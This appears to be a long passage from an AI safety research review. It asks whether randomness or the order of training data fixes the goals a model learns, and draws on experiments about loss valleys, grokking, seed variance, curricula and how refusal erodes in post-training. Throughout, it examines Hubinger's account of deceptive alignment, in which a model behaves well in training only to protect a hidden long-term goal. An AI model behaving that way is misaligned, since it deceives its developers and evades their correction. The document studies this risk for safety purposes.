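Under process 1, inspecting the half-trained model would reveal nothing about its eventual goal, but a developer who disliked the result could repeat the final steps and have an even chance of getting the other goal. Under process 2, inspecting the half-trained model might reveal its eventual goal, but repeating the second half of training would seldom change it, so the developer would have to go back nearly to the start.

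### Forked runs in image classifiers

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ran a version of this test on image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, θ₁ and θ₂, in varying proportions:

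θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

If the mixtures perform about as well as the two networks, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and one can picture them in the same valley of the loss. If the error rises between them, a barrier separates them. Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier as the highest error along the line minus the average error of the two networks, and called the parent stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

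Of the networks forked at the very start of training, only the smallest, trained on handwritten digits, was stable. For the others, some mixtures of the copies did no better than random guessing, even though the copies started with identical weights. Later forks had lower barriers, and every network became stable well before the end of training.

| Network | Images | Share of training completed when forks became stable |
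|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger photographs) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

(These figures come from errors on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not do so at any of the points tested.)

Copies forked later have less time to drift apart, which could explain why they stay together. So the experimenters trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full run's worth of steps after the fork, with the learning rate reset to its starting schedule. The copies forked later still stayed together.

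This looks like process 2, in which early randomness determines which valley the network enters and later randomness can't move it out. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using much smaller disturbances. During an initial chaotic phase, even a tiny perturbation reliably made two otherwise identical runs diverge, but the effect of perturbing a run faded rapidly as training went on.

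Two copies of a network can share a valley and still behave differently. Frankle and colleagues also counted how many test images the two copies classified differently. For the full networks, this number stayed roughly the same whenever the copies forked, so those forked after the networks became stable shared a valley but disagreed about as many images as those forked at the start. In networks with most of their weights removed, the number did fall as stability increased. These results suggest that training fixes a learned goal early if the goal behaves like the choice of valley, but that later randomness still matters if it behaves like the answers to individual images.

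### Which valley goes with which shortcut?

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, linked the valley a model ends up in to its behaviour, using models that McCoy and colleagues had trained. They took the five models that best resisted the shared-words shortcut and the five that relied on it most, then mixed the weights of each pair. Pairs with the same strategy generally connected well, but pairs with different strategies often had a barrier between them, even in the loss on ordinary examples.

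Juneja and colleagues sorted all the models using a distance called the convexity gap, which is the height of the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. The models formed two clusters. Those in the smaller one tended to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger one used syntax but tended toward a different shortcut, treating a sentence as implying any grammatical phrase it contains. Cluster membership predicted performance on the shared-words test much better than a standard measure of how steep the valley was around each model. Models near the boundary behaved a little like those in the other cluster.

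The same paper has some evidence about timing, from another task in which BERT models judged whether two questions were duplicates. As training continued, some shortcut-prone models near the boundary drifted toward the better cluster, but those near the centre of their own cluster became more entrenched, so longer training would not have moved them out. Juneja and colleagues conclude that loss valleys can trap a run and that its final strategy may be predictable early.

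This supports Hubinger's reading of the BERT results better than the spread in accuracy does. This support is still indirect, because Juneja and colleagues tracked runs through training without forking them, and they used a different task from the one Hubinger cites. They also don't separate the effect of the classifier's initial weights from the effect of the first batches of data. They suggest that the length of pretraining, among other factors, may influence which valley a run enters. Their results differ from earlier work on images, where fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model tended to end up in the same valley.

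*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2023) examines what a barrier implies about how two models work. Lubana and colleagues call models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. A model that identifies objects by their background and one that uses their shape would be dissimilar, even if they scored equally well in training. The researchers conjecture that two trained models that lack linear connectivity must use dissimilar mechanisms. The conjecture allows for symmetries, such as reordering a network's units, which change the weights but not what the network computes.

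To test it, the experimenters added a small box to each training photograph, whose position indicated the correct label. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it ignored it. A gently curved path of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but no straight line did. The experimenters then fine-tuned box-reliant networks on 2,500 photographs without boxes. In one case, the fine-tuned network scored 75.7 percent on photographs without boxes, but when the experimenters kept the box and swapped the picture behind it, the network still gave the answer matching the box 83.4 percent of the time. A training method designed to push the network across a loss barrier and make it ignore the box reduced this to 8.75 percent.

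Under the conjecture, a barrier suggests different mechanisms, but the absence of one does not guarantee that the mechanisms are the same. Lubana and colleagues describe theoretical cases in which models with different mechanisms have no barrier between them. They prove the conjecture only for a simple network and simplified data, and otherwise rely on experiments. Their networks also differed because they were trained on different images, so applying the result to networks that differ only in their seed is an extrapolation, though the BERT clusters fit it well.

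### Grokking, where early differences disappear

Early differences between runs don't always last. In grokking, a network fits its training examples but performs poorly on new ones, then begins to generalize much later. Hubinger cites an arithmetic task in which the network seems to learn miscellaneous things for a long time before converging on exactly the right algorithm. He takes this as evidence for low path dependence, because what happened earlier in training didn't change the final result.

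*The Order Is The Message* (2026) includes a small check of this kind. With the training examples in a fixed random order, networks trained from six seeds all generalized within 700 passes through the data. The same frequency was strongest in the learned embeddings (the network's internal representation of its inputs) for every seed tested, even though the subset of examples differed between seeds.

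Grokking therefore separates the two kinds of consistency that Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish. One finished network predicts another well, but a checkpoint from the long delay before generalization may predict either one poorly. An experimenter who compared seeds halfway through training might find large differences and wrongly conclude that the runs would stay different.

Whether an effect of the training path is visible can also depend on what one measures. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference talk presented by Dmitry Manning-Coe, compared networks that grokked with networks that improved steadily. The tasks were modular addition, recognizing handwritten digits and classifying phases of the Ising model, a simple physical model of magnetism. Both kinds of network learned the same features, but they differed by up to a factor of ten in how efficiently they encoded them. Although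 the researchers induced the two paths deliberately, so this was not variation between seeds, comparing only the features would have missed the effect of the path.

Grokking is an imperfect guide to learned goals, because in arithmetic one correct algorithm does best on the test and the network eventually learns it. In CoinRun, by contrast, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward throughout training. If runs differed early on in which goal they learned, that difference would disappear only if something other than reward, such as a preference for simpler solutions, pushed every run toward the same goal.

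### When a run's outcome becomes fixed

More recent experiments have looked for when outcomes separate, and their results differ. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a result that resembles process 2. It covers 278 pretraining runs with different seeds, each followed by fine-tuning. The runs fell into tiers by how well the fine-tuned models generalized. These tiers separated early in fine-tuning and stayed separate, but neither early pretraining loss nor performance on held-out pretraining tasks had distinguished them.

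The experimenters repeated fine-tuning with fourteen seeds for each of seven pretrained models that covered the range of tiers, so the runs in effect forked at the end of pretraining. The paper concludes that pretraining determines the differences in generalization. The experimenters also compared the models at matched pretraining loss, using checkpoints from between 230,000 and 656,000 steps. The results correlated strongly with those from the final checkpoints (r = 0.84), so the ranking was largely in place by then. It is less clear how much earlier the ranking formed.

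Seeds can also disagree because they learn the same ability at different times. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, the seeds formed two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed language models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and found that certain abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention pattern the task required (which earlier words to draw on).

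A third possible process is random timing. Suppose a run has the same small chance of acquiring an ability at every step and never loses it, and half the runs have it when training stops. Then 29 percent would already have had it at the midpoint. Forks made at the midpoint from those runs would all keep the ability, while only some forks of the other runs would acquire it, so two forks of the same run would agree 71 percent of the time overall. The runs disagree partly because of when the experimenter stopped, and with enough further training they would all acquire the ability. Goals could behave the same way if a better-fitting goal tended to replace a cruder one at an unpredictable time.

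Reinforcement learning seems the most natural setting for a self-reinforcing process because agents gather their own data. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model in which the starting point selects one of two lasting outcomes. To test for the same split in neural networks, the experimenters trained narrow and wide networks from three different starting tendencies, with 20 seeds for each combination. All 60 narrow networks ended on one side of the measured outcome, and all 60 wide ones ended on the other. The starting point did not select the outcome in these networks, so a plausible feedback loop is not enough to show that early chance decides the result.

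### What disagreement does establish

When competent models trained from different seeds reliably pursue different goals, the recipe allows more than one goal, and which one a model learns depends on chance. This is true whether the decisive difference is in the initial weights, the first batches or the last ones. A developer who gets a well-behaved model from such a recipe therefore cannot assume that repeating it will produce another, and needs to test each finished model.

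The maze agents split almost evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. Only forked runs or a series of checkpoints could show whether each agent's preference was already present a tenth of the way through training or could still have changed near the end.

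## Does agreement between seeds rule out path dependence?

Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The seed made almost no difference to that preference, but this doesn't rule out path dependence, because every agent trained on random mazes from the first step to the last. The experiment doesn't show what the agents would have preferred if, say, the mazes had come in order of difficulty.

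### Variation within and between curricula

Let Y be the outcome of a training run. For a learned goal, Y can be 1 if the finished model pursues the goal and 0 if it doesn't. With the rest of the recipe fixed, the outcome is a function of the curriculum C and the seed S:

Y = f(C, S)

S includes whatever shuffling takes place within the order that C lays down. If the seed is independent of the curriculum, a standard result in probability theory, the law of total variance, splits the variation in Y into two parts:

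Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

The first term is the variance between seeds under a single curriculum, averaged over all curricula. The second is the variance between the curricula's average outcomes. Repeating one curriculum with new seeds estimates the variance for that curriculum, which is only one of the values averaged in the first term. It gives no information about the second term, however many seeds are used.

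Suppose a goal appears in 98 percent of runs under order A and 2 percent under order B, and both orders are equally likely. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance within each order is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The goal appears in half of all runs, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining 0.2304 is the variance between the orders, which equals 0.48² because each order's average lies 0.48 from the overall average.

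| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds within an order | 0.0196 | 8% |
| Differences between the orders' averages | 0.2304 | 92% |
| Total | 0.25 | 100% |

An experimenter who trained ten seeds under order A would have an 82 percent chance of finding the goal in all ten, and another who used order B would have the same chance of finding it in none. Both would probably report perfect agreement between seeds, even though their models would have opposite goals.

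The 8 percent figure depends on how often each order occurs. If developers used order A 99 times in 100, seeds would account for about 68 percent of the variance, although switching to order B would still change the frequency of the goal by 96 percentage points. The gap between the averages is therefore a better guide to what a curriculum can do than the shares of variance.

*Nanopath* (2026) gives real figures of this kind for models that analyse images of tissue, trained under two recipes with three seeds each. Benchmark scores ranged from 0.616 to 0.620 under the first recipe and from 0.645 to 0.646 under the second. The gap between the two averages was 16 times the pooled standard deviation between seeds. If the two recipes were equally likely, seeds would account for only about 1.5 percent of the variance in scores. The standard deviation between seeds was about five times as large under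 the first recipe, though three seeds are too few to establish a real difference. These figures are for scores rather than goals, and they compare two recipes rather than two orders of the same data. Still, anyone who had seen only one recipe's three seeds would have badly underestimated how much the score could change.

The second term doesn't capture every effect of order. Suppose order A produced the goal only in odd-numbered seeds and order B only in even-numbered ones. Each order would produce the goal in half the seeds, so the variance between curricula would be zero, yet switching the order would change whether each model learned the goal. But the seeds would then disagree with each other under either order.

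### Why shuffling can't stand in for a curriculum

Different seeds shuffle the training data into different orders, but as in the earlier example of arithmetic and algebra problems, every shuffle mixes the material in about the same proportion. A short calculation shows how little the proportion varies.

Suppose that K of the N documents in a corpus are of one kind, such as arithmetic problems. After a random shuffle, the number of them in the first half of the corpus has an average of K/2 and a variance of

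K(N − K) / (4(N − 1))

If K is much smaller than N, this is about K/4. The share of the K documents that falls in the first half then has a standard deviation of about

0.5 / √K

| Documents of the kind (K) | Standard deviation of the share in the first half |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 percentage points |

With 10,000 such documents, nearly every shuffle puts between 48.5 and 51.5 percent of them in the first half. The probability that a shuffle puts 55 percent there, ten standard deviations above the average, is around 10⁻²³. A curriculum can set the share to 0 or 100 percent, and no feasible number of seeds would produce a shuffle close to either.

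The same point applies to training steps. Each batch from a shuffled corpus is a small random sample, so on average a step follows the gradient of the loss on the whole corpus. Different shuffles add different noise to that common direction. If a curriculum puts arithmetic first, the early steps follow the gradient of the loss on arithmetic alone, which may point in a different direction.

When training repeats its data, shuffling can change even less. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models that classified strings of parentheses. Some learned to check that the parentheses nested properly, others only that equal numbers opened and closed. Training went through the same 200,000 strings five times, and a "shuffle seed" set the order within each pass, so every model saw each string once in each fifth of training. Varying the shuffle seed therefore could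 not reveal whether showing one type of string early and another late would have affected which rule a model learned.

A large spread between shuffles also doesn't show that the order of the material matters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that reshuffling the data and changing the initial weights had nearly equal effects, and connects this with earlier findings that a little instability is enough to cause most of the variation between runs. A new shuffle may therefore act mainly as a small disturbance, much like a change to a few weights, and what the model saw first may have little to do with the spread.

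The three seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* shared one shuffle, so the paper calls the spread between them a lower bound on the full seed variance. It proposes a one-line code change that would give each run its own shuffle. This would make the estimate of seed variance more complete, but all the runs would still follow the same curriculum.

Rare documents are an exception. If only four documents mattered, about one shuffle in eight would put all four in the same half of training. A large set of seeds would then vary their timing widely, so agreement between the seeds would be real evidence that the timing was unimportant. The argument against relying on shuffles applies to kinds of material that appear thousands of times, such as game levels with the coin on the right.

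### An early proxy that every run shares

Suppose again that every CoinRun agent learns "go right" early and keeps that goal, because training then has little left to correct. Suppose also that a few training levels have the coin in a random place, and that a curriculum presents those levels first. The agents might then learn "get the coin" and keep that goal instead. The seeds would agree under either order, even though each agent's goal would depend on its early training.

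Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a process in which learning feature A makes it easier to learn feature C, and learning B makes it easier to learn D, but a model can't have both C and D. They class this as high path dependence because an early intervention can affect whether the model ends up with C or D. If A always came before B, either because its data came first or because it was easier to learn, every seed would finish with C. In another sketch, which illustrates low path dependence, all runs reach the same end state regardless of the order in which features form. The finished models from several seeds would look equally uniform in both cases.

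They also suggest how an early feature might persist. Once it does a job well enough, it can "screen off" the need for another way of doing that job and reduce the gradient that would otherwise have built the alternative.

Hubinger allows for this combination. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an audience member asked whether high and low path dependence covered every possibility. He said they didn't, because one might be able to predict the result both from early training and from what similar runs had done. For simplicity, he treated the two as mutually exclusive in the rest of the talk.

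Hubinger's account of deception under high path dependence would also work if all the seeds agreed. Once a model behaves well only to protect a long-term goal, it performs equally well in training whatever that goal is. Gradient descent then puts no pressure on the goal, apart from regularization (an added penalty, usually on large weights). Hubinger describes the model's proxies as having "crystallized" at this point. The goal it keeps depends on which proxies it has picked up by then. If the models from every seed have picked up the same proxies, they will all keep the same goal, and they will agree because of what happened early in training.

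Other arguments about deception depend on the order in which a model's properties develop. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that deception is very unlikely if a model understands the goal its developers are training it towards before it becomes strongly goal-directed. He also thinks the dangerous orders of development are unlikely. Agreement between seeds couldn't settle his disagreement with Hubinger, because the runs might all develop in the safe order or all in the dangerous one.

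If all the runs share an early proxy because of their curriculum, a different curriculum might displace it. The proxy may be harder to displace if they share it because it is easy to learn. In one experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the easier of two features still dominated a network's internal representations even when the network learned the harder one first, though by a smaller margin.

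A developer who found a bad goal in ten out of ten runs would gain little by trying more seeds. But if all the runs acquired the goal at the same early stage, a change at that stage could improve all of them, and the developer would learn something useful about the other runs by inspecting one of them then.

Runs with different seeds can agree even when their shared result is sensitive to something they have in common. One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* counted induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, as evidence against path dependence. They form suddenly, at around the same point in training, across a range of model sizes and architectures. But the commenter had also found, anecdotally, that the timing was very sensitive to how the model represents the positions of words. That representation is a choice of architecture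 rather than part of the training path, but comparing seeds would not have revealed its effect because every seed shares it.

### What agreeing runs do show

Agreement between seeds is still useful evidence. Suppose each seed had a 20 percent chance of producing a different outcome. The probability that ten runs would all give the usual outcome would then be only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so ten agreeing runs make this hypothesis less plausible. How much agreement tells us depends on which hypotheses we compare.

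| Hypothesis | Probability that ten seeds under one curriculum agree |
|---|---|
| Each seed is equally likely to produce either of two goals | 0.002 |
| Each seed has a 20% chance of tipping into another goal | 0.107 |
| Each seed has a 5% chance of tipping into another goal | 0.599 |
| The curriculum decides the goal, and the seed has no effect | 1 |
| Neither the curriculum nor the seed has any effect | 1 |

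Suppose we initially give equal weight to three of these: the 20 percent chance of tipping, the case where the curriculum decides, and the case where nothing has any effect. After ten agreeing runs, the probability of the first falls from 33 to about 5 percent, and each of the others rises to about 47 percent. In this example, agreement between seeds makes systematic path dependence more likely, because it counts against a rival explanation.

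Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional bad outcomes. If all ten agree, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With three runs, a common number in published experiments, it could be as high as 63 percent. An experimenter would need 59 agreeing runs to bring this upper limit below 5 percent.

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that setups sensitive to the seed also tend to be sensitive to the curriculum. If so, agreement between seeds would be evidence about curricula too. If, for example, the curriculum mattered in 60 percent of the setups where seeds disagreed but only 20 percent of those where they agreed, agreement would be a good reason to expect the curriculum not to matter. But Hebbar and Hubinger give no such figures.

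Training could erase the differences between sets of random initial weights yet preserve those created by the first stage of a curriculum. Random initial weights contain no learned features, whereas the first stage leaves working features for later training to build on. This limits another, more mechanical argument for generalizing from seeds to curricula. The early part of a curriculum can affect the final stage only through what it leaves behind, mainly the weights, so the earlier order couldn't matter if the final stage led to the same model from any starting weights. Agreement between seeds shows only that training can erase differences between sets of random weights.

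Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, a study of historical processes in politics and economics, sets out conditions under which a process settles into the same long-run pattern regardless of its starting point or later history. The process must have a finite number of possible states, a fixed rule for moving between them, and a way to get from any state to any other. A curriculum breaks the fixed-rule condition, because the rule changes when the data do. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and Page notes that a process with very many states may take so long to settle that the prediction means little in practice.

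Seeds can also agree because the test is too coarse. *Nanopath* includes a check on ten networks whose main part had random, untrained weights. Their overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.0028, not much more than the 0.0023 between the trained seeds of one recipe. Close agreement on an overall score therefore need not come from training.

To rule out path dependence, seeds would have to agree on every test that matters, since a single well-chosen test can reveal a disagreement. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post thought that no existing training process had been conclusively shown to have low path dependence, because this would require proving that two models are basically equivalent on basically all inputs. For example, changing the colour of one test object was enough to make the maze agents trained on a yellow line disagree.

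### Does a change of data count?

If two recipes produce different goals but also used different data, someone might object that this isn't path dependence. Changing the data changes what training aims at, so we should expect a different result. On this view, only reordering the same data can reveal path dependence.

A commenter on Hubinger's talk, for example, argued that a model's preference for one feature over another depends on the training data. Hubinger had described a classifier trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. When the experimenter swaps the colours, he said, the model always turns out to have learned colour and not shape. The commenter said that image networks rely on texture because standard training crops the pictures so tightly that a consistent shape is rarely visible. With looser crops, the networks reliably learn shape.

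If the commenter is right, seeds would agree on texture under one recipe and on shape under the other. But the two groups of networks saw different images throughout training, so the result is no evidence that the order mattered. Neither is the result for the CoinRun agents that trained with a few randomly placed coins, since those levels made "go right" a worse fit to the reward.

Page similarly calls a process path-dependent if the order of past events can affect the outcome. If the outcome depends on which events happened but not on their order, he calls the process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path-dependent". By this standard, the Pólya urn is only phat-dependent. Drawing three red balls and then a blue one leaves the same urn as drawing the blue one first, and the chance of the next colour depends only on the urn's contents. Likewise, a network would be phat-dependent on its training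 examples if changing the examples changed the resulting network but reordering them never did.

Another commenter on Hubinger's talk questioned whether his assumptions led to path dependence. The commenter argued that if every step reduces the loss over all the training data, different orderings of the same data will produce the same sequence of updates. This is exactly true if each step uses the whole dataset, because the data then has no order, and roughly true on average for random batches. It fails for a curriculum whose early batches contain only one kind of material, since those steps reduce the loss on that material and may not reduce it on the rest.

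But counting only reorderings would exclude some cases that look like path dependence. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines the term in economics as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, "rather than simply on current conditions". He adds that choices made under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change. Suppose two CoinRun agents first train on different levels, one with the coin always on the right and the other with the coin in random places. Both then train on the same levels for a long final stage. If they still have different goals at the end, the current conditions can't explain the difference. This is path dependence in Puffert's sense, though it isn't a reordering, because the agents' total data differed. Hebbar and Hubinger's definition covers it too, since they list injecting special training examples among the early interventions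 that might affect a final model.

The definitions therefore give different answers for the same experiment. In each case below, the seeds agree within each recipe but the two recipes produce different goals.

| What differs between the recipes | Kirk | Hebbar and Hubinger | Page | Puffert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | Only if "data ordering" includes deliberate orders | Path dependence | Path dependence | Path dependence |
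| Early data, with the same final stage | Not path dependence | Path dependence | Not enough to show that order matters | Path dependence |
| Data throughout | Not path dependence | Path dependence if the change was small | Not enough to show that order matters | Not path dependence |

(Page and Puffert were writing about societies and economies, so their columns apply their definitions by analogy.)

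In reinforcement learning, an agent that meets the same levels in a different order will gather different experience. Requiring identical data would therefore rule out almost every comparison of orders, including those in which early behaviour shapes later experience. A more workable rule is to hold fixed everything the experimenters supply and count any differences in experience as part of the path.

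This choice also affects the variance decomposition. If C ranges over different orders of the same material, the variance between curricula measures systematic path dependence. If C also includes different datasets, the same term mixes the effect of order with the effect of a new training target. Someone testing Hubinger's argument about early proxies needs to separate these effects. This matters less to a developer who wants to know whether another laboratory's model will have the same goal, because laboratories differ in both data and order.

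## What happens when the order of training is changed on purpose?

Varying the seed within one curriculum can't show what another curriculum would have done, so experimenters have to change the order of training themselves. The cleanest experiment trains two models on the same data in opposite orders and compares the difference between them with the difference between seeds. If order matters, experimenters then need to find out whether early or late training has more influence. Hubinger's account of deception requires early training to have an effect that later training doesn't remove. But order would also matter if a model retained most of what it learned last, and then a developer could correct a bad early influence with more training.

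The main experiments of this kind date from 2026. They measured weights, refusals, survey answers and scores on short tests. Unlike the CoinRun experiment, none put a model in a situation where two candidate goals would lead to different actions.

### What swapping two steps does to the weights

Suppose a model takes one gradient step on data A and then one on data B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights θ₀, and let η be the step size. The first step leads to θ₀ − ηg_A. The second step uses B's gradient at this new point, which is about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Here H_B is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. The model therefore ends at about

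θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

Taking B first gives the same expression with A and B exchanged, so the two orders differ by

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The combined pull of the two sources is proportional to η and doesn't depend on order. The effect of order is proportional to η², so with small steps it is much smaller. (This holds for plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as AdamW, a common choice for language models, keep running averages of past gradients, and these can make the effect of order proportional to η as well.)

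In a minimal example, a model has a single weight θ, the loss on A is θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the loss on B is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. If θ starts at 0.5 and the learning rate η is 0.1, one step on each source leads to 0.505 if B comes last and 0.495 if A comes last, so the later source has more influence. With twenty steps on one source followed by twenty on the other, the gap between the two orders grows to 0.77.

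If both copies then continue on the same data, with a loss of the same curvature, each step shrinks the gap between them by 10 percent, so about 12 percent of it remains after twenty steps. The order of training can therefore make a large difference when training stops, even if further training would erase it. A permanent effect requires something more, such as forked runs ending up in separate loss valleys, as Frankle and colleagues found.

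Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested the formula on four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. He trained each model on pairs of sources, such as code and news, in both orders, with one step per source. He then used the formula to identify which order had produced each of the two finished models. It was right in 66 of 72 cases, where guessing would be right half the time. The method needs both finished models, since with only one it did no better than chance for three of the four language models.

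An order effect is systematic only if it comes from the kinds of data rather than the particular examples drawn. Sweeney checked this on three models by recomputing the formula from fresh batches of the same sources. He compared the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) whose predictions the order affected most. Between 93 and 97 percent stayed the same, while random weight changes of the same size shared only 35 to 49 percent. So a new sample of code and news would have produced much the same order effect.

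The effect faded quickly. In 20 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, Sweeney gave both versions the same further updates on a third source and tracked how much of their difference still lay in the original direction. In the 18 runs that began with a difference in the predicted direction, the median share fell to 27 percent after four updates, 14 percent after eight and 7 percent after sixteen. This looks like the one-weight example, although the measure would miss any remaining difference in other directions. Sweeney measured only weights and prediction loss, so his results don't show whether the order changed the models' behavior.

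### The last text before post-training

Longer blocks of training can leave an effect that survives later stages. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens of training. They trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of the earlier amount. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text consisting of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques and revisions of those drafts. The other four received, respectively, web text with a different filter, writing about how AI should behave, mathematical text, and synthetic educational text.

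All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They next went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to a prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The preferences rewarded helpfulness, and refusals fell as a side effect. Lu and colleagues repeated these later stages with three seeds and measured how much refusal each branch lost during DPO.

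After supervised fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2 percent. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 ± 0.8 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 ± 0.1 in the safety branch (± standard deviation across seeds). These drops differ by 8.2 points, about nine times the standard deviation of that difference, and an evaluation just before DPO would not have revealed it.

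These two branches were trained on different text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of order. To isolate it, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the differently filtered web text, 500 million tokens of each, in opposite orders. The later stages were again identical and used three seeds.

| Test of harmful requests | Refusal lost, safety text last | Refusal lost, safety text first | Difference |
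|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points | 12.7 points | 10.1 points |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 points | 44.2 points | 19.0 points |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 34.8 points | 50.7 points | 15.9 points |
| Average | 20.9 points | 35.9 points | 15.0 points |

Lu and colleagues report these figures as averages over the seeds, without standard deviations. But in the web and safety branches, the standard deviation on each test was at most 1.5 points, so differences of 10 to 19 points are probably too large to come from seed variation. About a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts also appear in the sources of the safety text, but the other two tests have almost no such overlap and show differences in the same direction.

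Because the two branches were trained on the same text in total, this is path dependence even by Page's strict standard. Running three seeds under only one order would have missed it, since their results would have agreed closely. But the result runs against the idea that an early influence locks itself in. The branch trained on the safety text first lost at least as much refusal as the web branch, which was never trained on it, so 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the protection. When the safety text came last, its effect lasted through all of the supervised fine-tuning and into DPO.

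Lu and colleagues varied the seeds only in the later stages. They did not repeat the 500-million-token windows with new shuffles, so chance events within a window could have contributed to the difference between branches. This is less worrying for the contrast between web and safety text, which was repeated on Pythia-1B, a model from another open family. On Pythia-1B, the web branch lost 25.3 ± 1.6 points and the safety branch lost 10.5 ± 1.4, although the safety branch also started about 5 points lower. The pair with opposite orders was not repeated on another model.

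The effect also depended on how large the last window was compared with the training before it. When Lu and colleagues used later checkpoints, the same 500 million tokens made up a smaller share, and the advantage of the safety text shrank:

| Tokens read before the window | Window as a share of earlier training | Advantage of safety over web text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
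| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

The first figure differs from 8.2 because it includes the overlapping test prompts. At 504 billion tokens, the standard deviation across seeds was 4.5 points, so the three-point advantage could be noise. Shrinking the window gave a similar pattern to using a later checkpoint. After 49 billion tokens, a window of 50 million tokens had a clear effect, while one of 5 million had almost none.

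The contrast also appeared when reinforcement learning replaced DPO. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59 percent accuracy. The web branch lost 16.9 ± 2.8 points of refusal, while the safety branch lost 6.1 ± 3.3. Results within each branch varied more across seeds than under DPO, but the seed-by-seed gap between branches averaged 10.8 points with a standard deviation of only 1.0. DPO had changed the weights of both branches by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety branch was not simply harder to change.

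These results concern refusal, which is a surface behaviour. The main measure counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", though a separate classifier that judges meaning agreed in 97 to 99 percent of cases. After DPO the safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and the branches differed at most weakly on a measure of how harmful their outputs were. Tests of personality, values and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) found no stable difference between branches. Lu and colleagues conclude that the last window changed how easily refusal wears away and did not shift the model's values more broadly.

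### Content and order

The other branches show that the protection depended on the content of the safety text as well as on its coming last. The writing about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, but it gave no consistent protection, and neither did the mathematical text or the second kind of web text. The synthetic educational text helped on some tests, and after DPO its branch did not differ significantly from the safety branch in overall refusal. A model that skipped the extra window lost 37.8 ± 0.7 points, more than the web branch, so extra training of any kind may help a little.

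Studies of pretraining data often vary only the content. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI systems. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

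This is good evidence that the effects of pretraining content can persist through post-training, but it doesn't show that the content's position in the sequence mattered, because the models were trained on different documents. The same documents might have had the same effect at any point. Testing this would require moving the same documents to different points in training, as Lu and colleagues did with the safety text. If only content matters, a developer should add the right documents and need not worry about timing. That advice would have failed in the OLMo experiment, where safety text added at the wrong point worked no better than no safety text.

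### Swapping two stages of post-training

The order of post-training stages is harder to study because the stages differ in method as well as data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from American opinion surveys. They kept only questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. They then varied the share of training answers that came from each group, from 0 to 100 percent.

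Their agreement score is the share of questions on which the model sides with one group, leaving out answers that match neither:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

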